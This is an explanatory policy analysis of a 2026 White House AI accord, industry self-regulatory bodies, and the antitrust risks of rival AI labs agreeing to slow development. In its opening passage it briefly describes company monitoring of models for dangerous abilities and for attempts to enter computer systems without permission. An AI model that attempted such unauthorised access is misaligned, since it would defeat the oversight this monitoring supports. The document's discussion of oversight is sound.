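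The Accord has four layers of control. First, each company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for attempts to enter computer systems without permission. An internal team and an outside auditor each check that this monitoring works. A board committee, which must be independent, receives their reports and makes sure someone acts on them.

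This design is sensible because an internal checker might find a fault that the engineers responsible for a safeguard miss, and the auditor can tell the board if managers ignore the checker. Banks and other listed companies have long used similar layers. But every layer depends on the company's own directors, who owe their duties to the company. The Accord has no penalties, and companies don't have to show the auditor's findings to anyone outside.

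On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), its leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition authorities. The Force met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA lists the dates they discussed:

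| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The dates make it much easier to notice a company that does nothing. Anyone can ask each signatory on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor, and one that has not will be embarrassed. But the auditors may start a month before the companies have minimum standards for them to check. Each company could also set its own minimum, so six clean audits would not mean that the six companies were equally safe.

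Zuckerberg and Huang signed the Accord although they had opposed the executive order, more likely because the Accord required little of them that they objected to than because recent incidents had changed their minds. The Accord leaves each company responsible for its own safety, as Zuckerberg had argued for.

### How the AI plans compare

| Body | What a company loses by being outside | Who checks the company | State power behind the body |
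|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Access to its industry's insurer, and possibly its licence | Teams that include staff from other utilities | The NRC can fine operators and shut plants |
| FINRA | Nearly all its business with the public | FINRA's examiners | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties |
| Frontier Model Forum | Confidential warnings | Nobody | None |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Undecided | Accredited auditors, and perhaps its own testers | None so far |
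| White House Accord | Nothing specified | An auditor that the company hires | Officials set dates but no penalties |

The Authority and the Accord both improve on the Forum by adding outside checks, which are weakest when a company can refuse them. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided in September not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the British government's AI Security Institute for testing before release, although most leading developers had accepted such tests for two years. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but the institute could not require the tests.

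Neither plan yet gives a company much to lose if it is excluded. Insurers and large customers could partly change that without a new law, by refusing to cover or buy from developers that lack the Authority's approval. A company would then think hard before leaving. The nuclear industry's insurer shows that this kind of pressure can work. But the law requires nuclear operators to carry insurance, while an AI developer with billions in cash might go without it.

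State backing is the hardest condition to meet. The White House has put its name to the Accord and officials are following its progress, which may put enough pressure on companies that depend on the government's goodwill. But that pressure can disappear with a change of mood or president, and it can't replace supervision of the industry body itself. Without the SEC's intervention in 1996, NASD would have had little reason to spend $100 million on policing its own dealers.

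Supporters of industry-led standards can point out that INPO existed within nine months of Three Mile Island, long before Congress could have designed a comparable inspectorate. A body that begins without legal power may also gain it later, as NASD did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues more broadly that good practices spread because talented recruits prefer companies that have them. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then usually become more interested in it. This could spread practices that recruits admire, but companies will feel less pressure to adopt safeguards that few people know about.

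Critics doubt that the companies should be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez leads a smaller competitor, so his motives are mixed too. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a different doubt, that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution mainly to respond to public worry.

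### Why rivals may not agree to slow down

A stronger industry body is also more likely to break competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are harshest on agreements to limit output because these are so often meant to raise prices.

A contract among AI companies to delay new models together is legally risky because it looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, also considers a more defensible design, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and orders a pause when one fails. A court might still treat these contracts as a joint agreement, since one company's failed test would stop its competitors' work.

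Felstead observes that a pause needs terms that a plaintiff could use to prove an illegal agreement. Rivals won't stop unless each is committed, can verify that the others have stopped, and knows that any company that cheats will suffer for it. A vague understanding is legally safer but probably wouldn't work.

Safety may not be an accepted defence either. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' association defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, since the possible harms of AI would fall on people who never bought anything from them. But no court has yet said so, and the companies' lawyers have to advise them without such a ruling.

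Ordinary safety standards are less risky than a pause, but they can break the law if companies use them against a competitor. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential American fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, and the plastic pipes lost, 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel makers could be liable. Gomez's complaint about a "cartel" is a warning about the same kind of abuse. If the Standards Authority required tests that only the largest companies could afford, its founders would gain an advantage even if they didn't intend to.

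### The waiver and the lawsuit

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) calls for slower AI development. It proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wanted democratic governments involved, in this essay and its later sequel. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and asked the government to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations.

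OpenAI disagreed that an antitrust exemption was needed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a slowdown but said the companies did not have to wait for one. Chris Lehane, its chief lobbyist, said OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. The two sides may have had different kinds of discussion in mind. Competitors can usually exchange warnings about security flaws lawfully, as competition authorities have said in the past, but an agreement on how fast to improve their products is much harder to defend.

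Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded within days that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Regulation can keep new competitors out, and an exemption would let existing companies stop competing with each other. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His objection is strong against a broad exemption but weaker against one limited to, say, sharing safety test results, which would do little to keep anyone out of the market.

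On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, the companies agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described intense pressure not to slow down alone (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

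The plaintiffs argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They accept that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption, and they do not object to a company slowing down by itself. OpenAI did something similar ten days later, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed to meet the company's safety standards.

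The suit faces difficulties because praising a competitor's essay is not clearly an agreement, and courts generally require more than similar behaviour or statements. American law also protects companies that jointly ask the government to act, and much of the essay and the July statement did that. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they found private messages in which the companies agreed how much each would slow down.

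Even a weak suit can make companies cautious, because successful plaintiffs in competition cases receive three times their losses. Suppose 10 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a slowdown made a year's subscription worth 5% less. The subscribers would have lost $12 each, or $120 million in total, and the companies would owe $360 million. By comparison, the largest fine for a single violation of California's law on frontier AI is $1 million.

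The Accord adds to the uncertainty because its signatories promised to "meet regularly to establish standards". Official encouragement is a poor defence, though the companies may feel safe because the White House invited them. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of oil companies that had jointly bought surplus petrol to support its price, although they argued that federal officials had known and approved. Ferguson's place on the Super Intelligence Force at least lets a competition official warn the companies early if their meetings go too far.

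### A lawful route to stronger standards

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked competition experts with a range of political views whether rivals that slow down for safety need special protection. Nearly all opposed having Congress create an exemption, and one pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. But many wanted the authorities to explain what is allowed. A company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue, and one respondent urged the authorities to answer such requests promptly.

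A favourable answer would help with testing and the exchange of warnings, but it could not provide everything Amodei wants. A company would learn only what federal officials intend to do, and state attorneys general and private subscribers could still sue.

Two older laws offer more protection. A 2004 act spares registered standards bodies, but not the companies that take part in them, from triple damages if their procedures are open and balanced. The Standards Authority might qualify if it gave smaller developers and outsiders a real voice, which would also answer some of Gomez's criticism. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors and gives those who follow them a defence against competition suits. The Attorney General must first consult the FTC's chairman and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. The government used the Act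 in 2020 to let suppliers of masks and other medical goods coordinate during the pandemic. No court has decided whether an agreement to slow AI research would qualify.

State supervision can protect an industry body from competition law as well as help it enforce its rules. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for ordering its members to cut off their direct telephone lines to two Texas dealers without giving the dealers a reason or a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that decision, so the Exchange was not exempt from competition law. In later cases the court did exempt practices that the SEC closely supervised. FINRA can therefore expel a firm from the market under rules that the SEC has approved. An unsupervised Standards Authority that tried to organise a boycott of a careless developer might lose in court.

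Felstead thinks the cleanest answer is a law that requires a pause. Amodei has moved in this direction with a November essay outlining legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. Congress has been slow to give an industry body legal backing before. It created the framework for NASD nine years after the 1929 stock market crash, and took another 45 years to require brokers to join.
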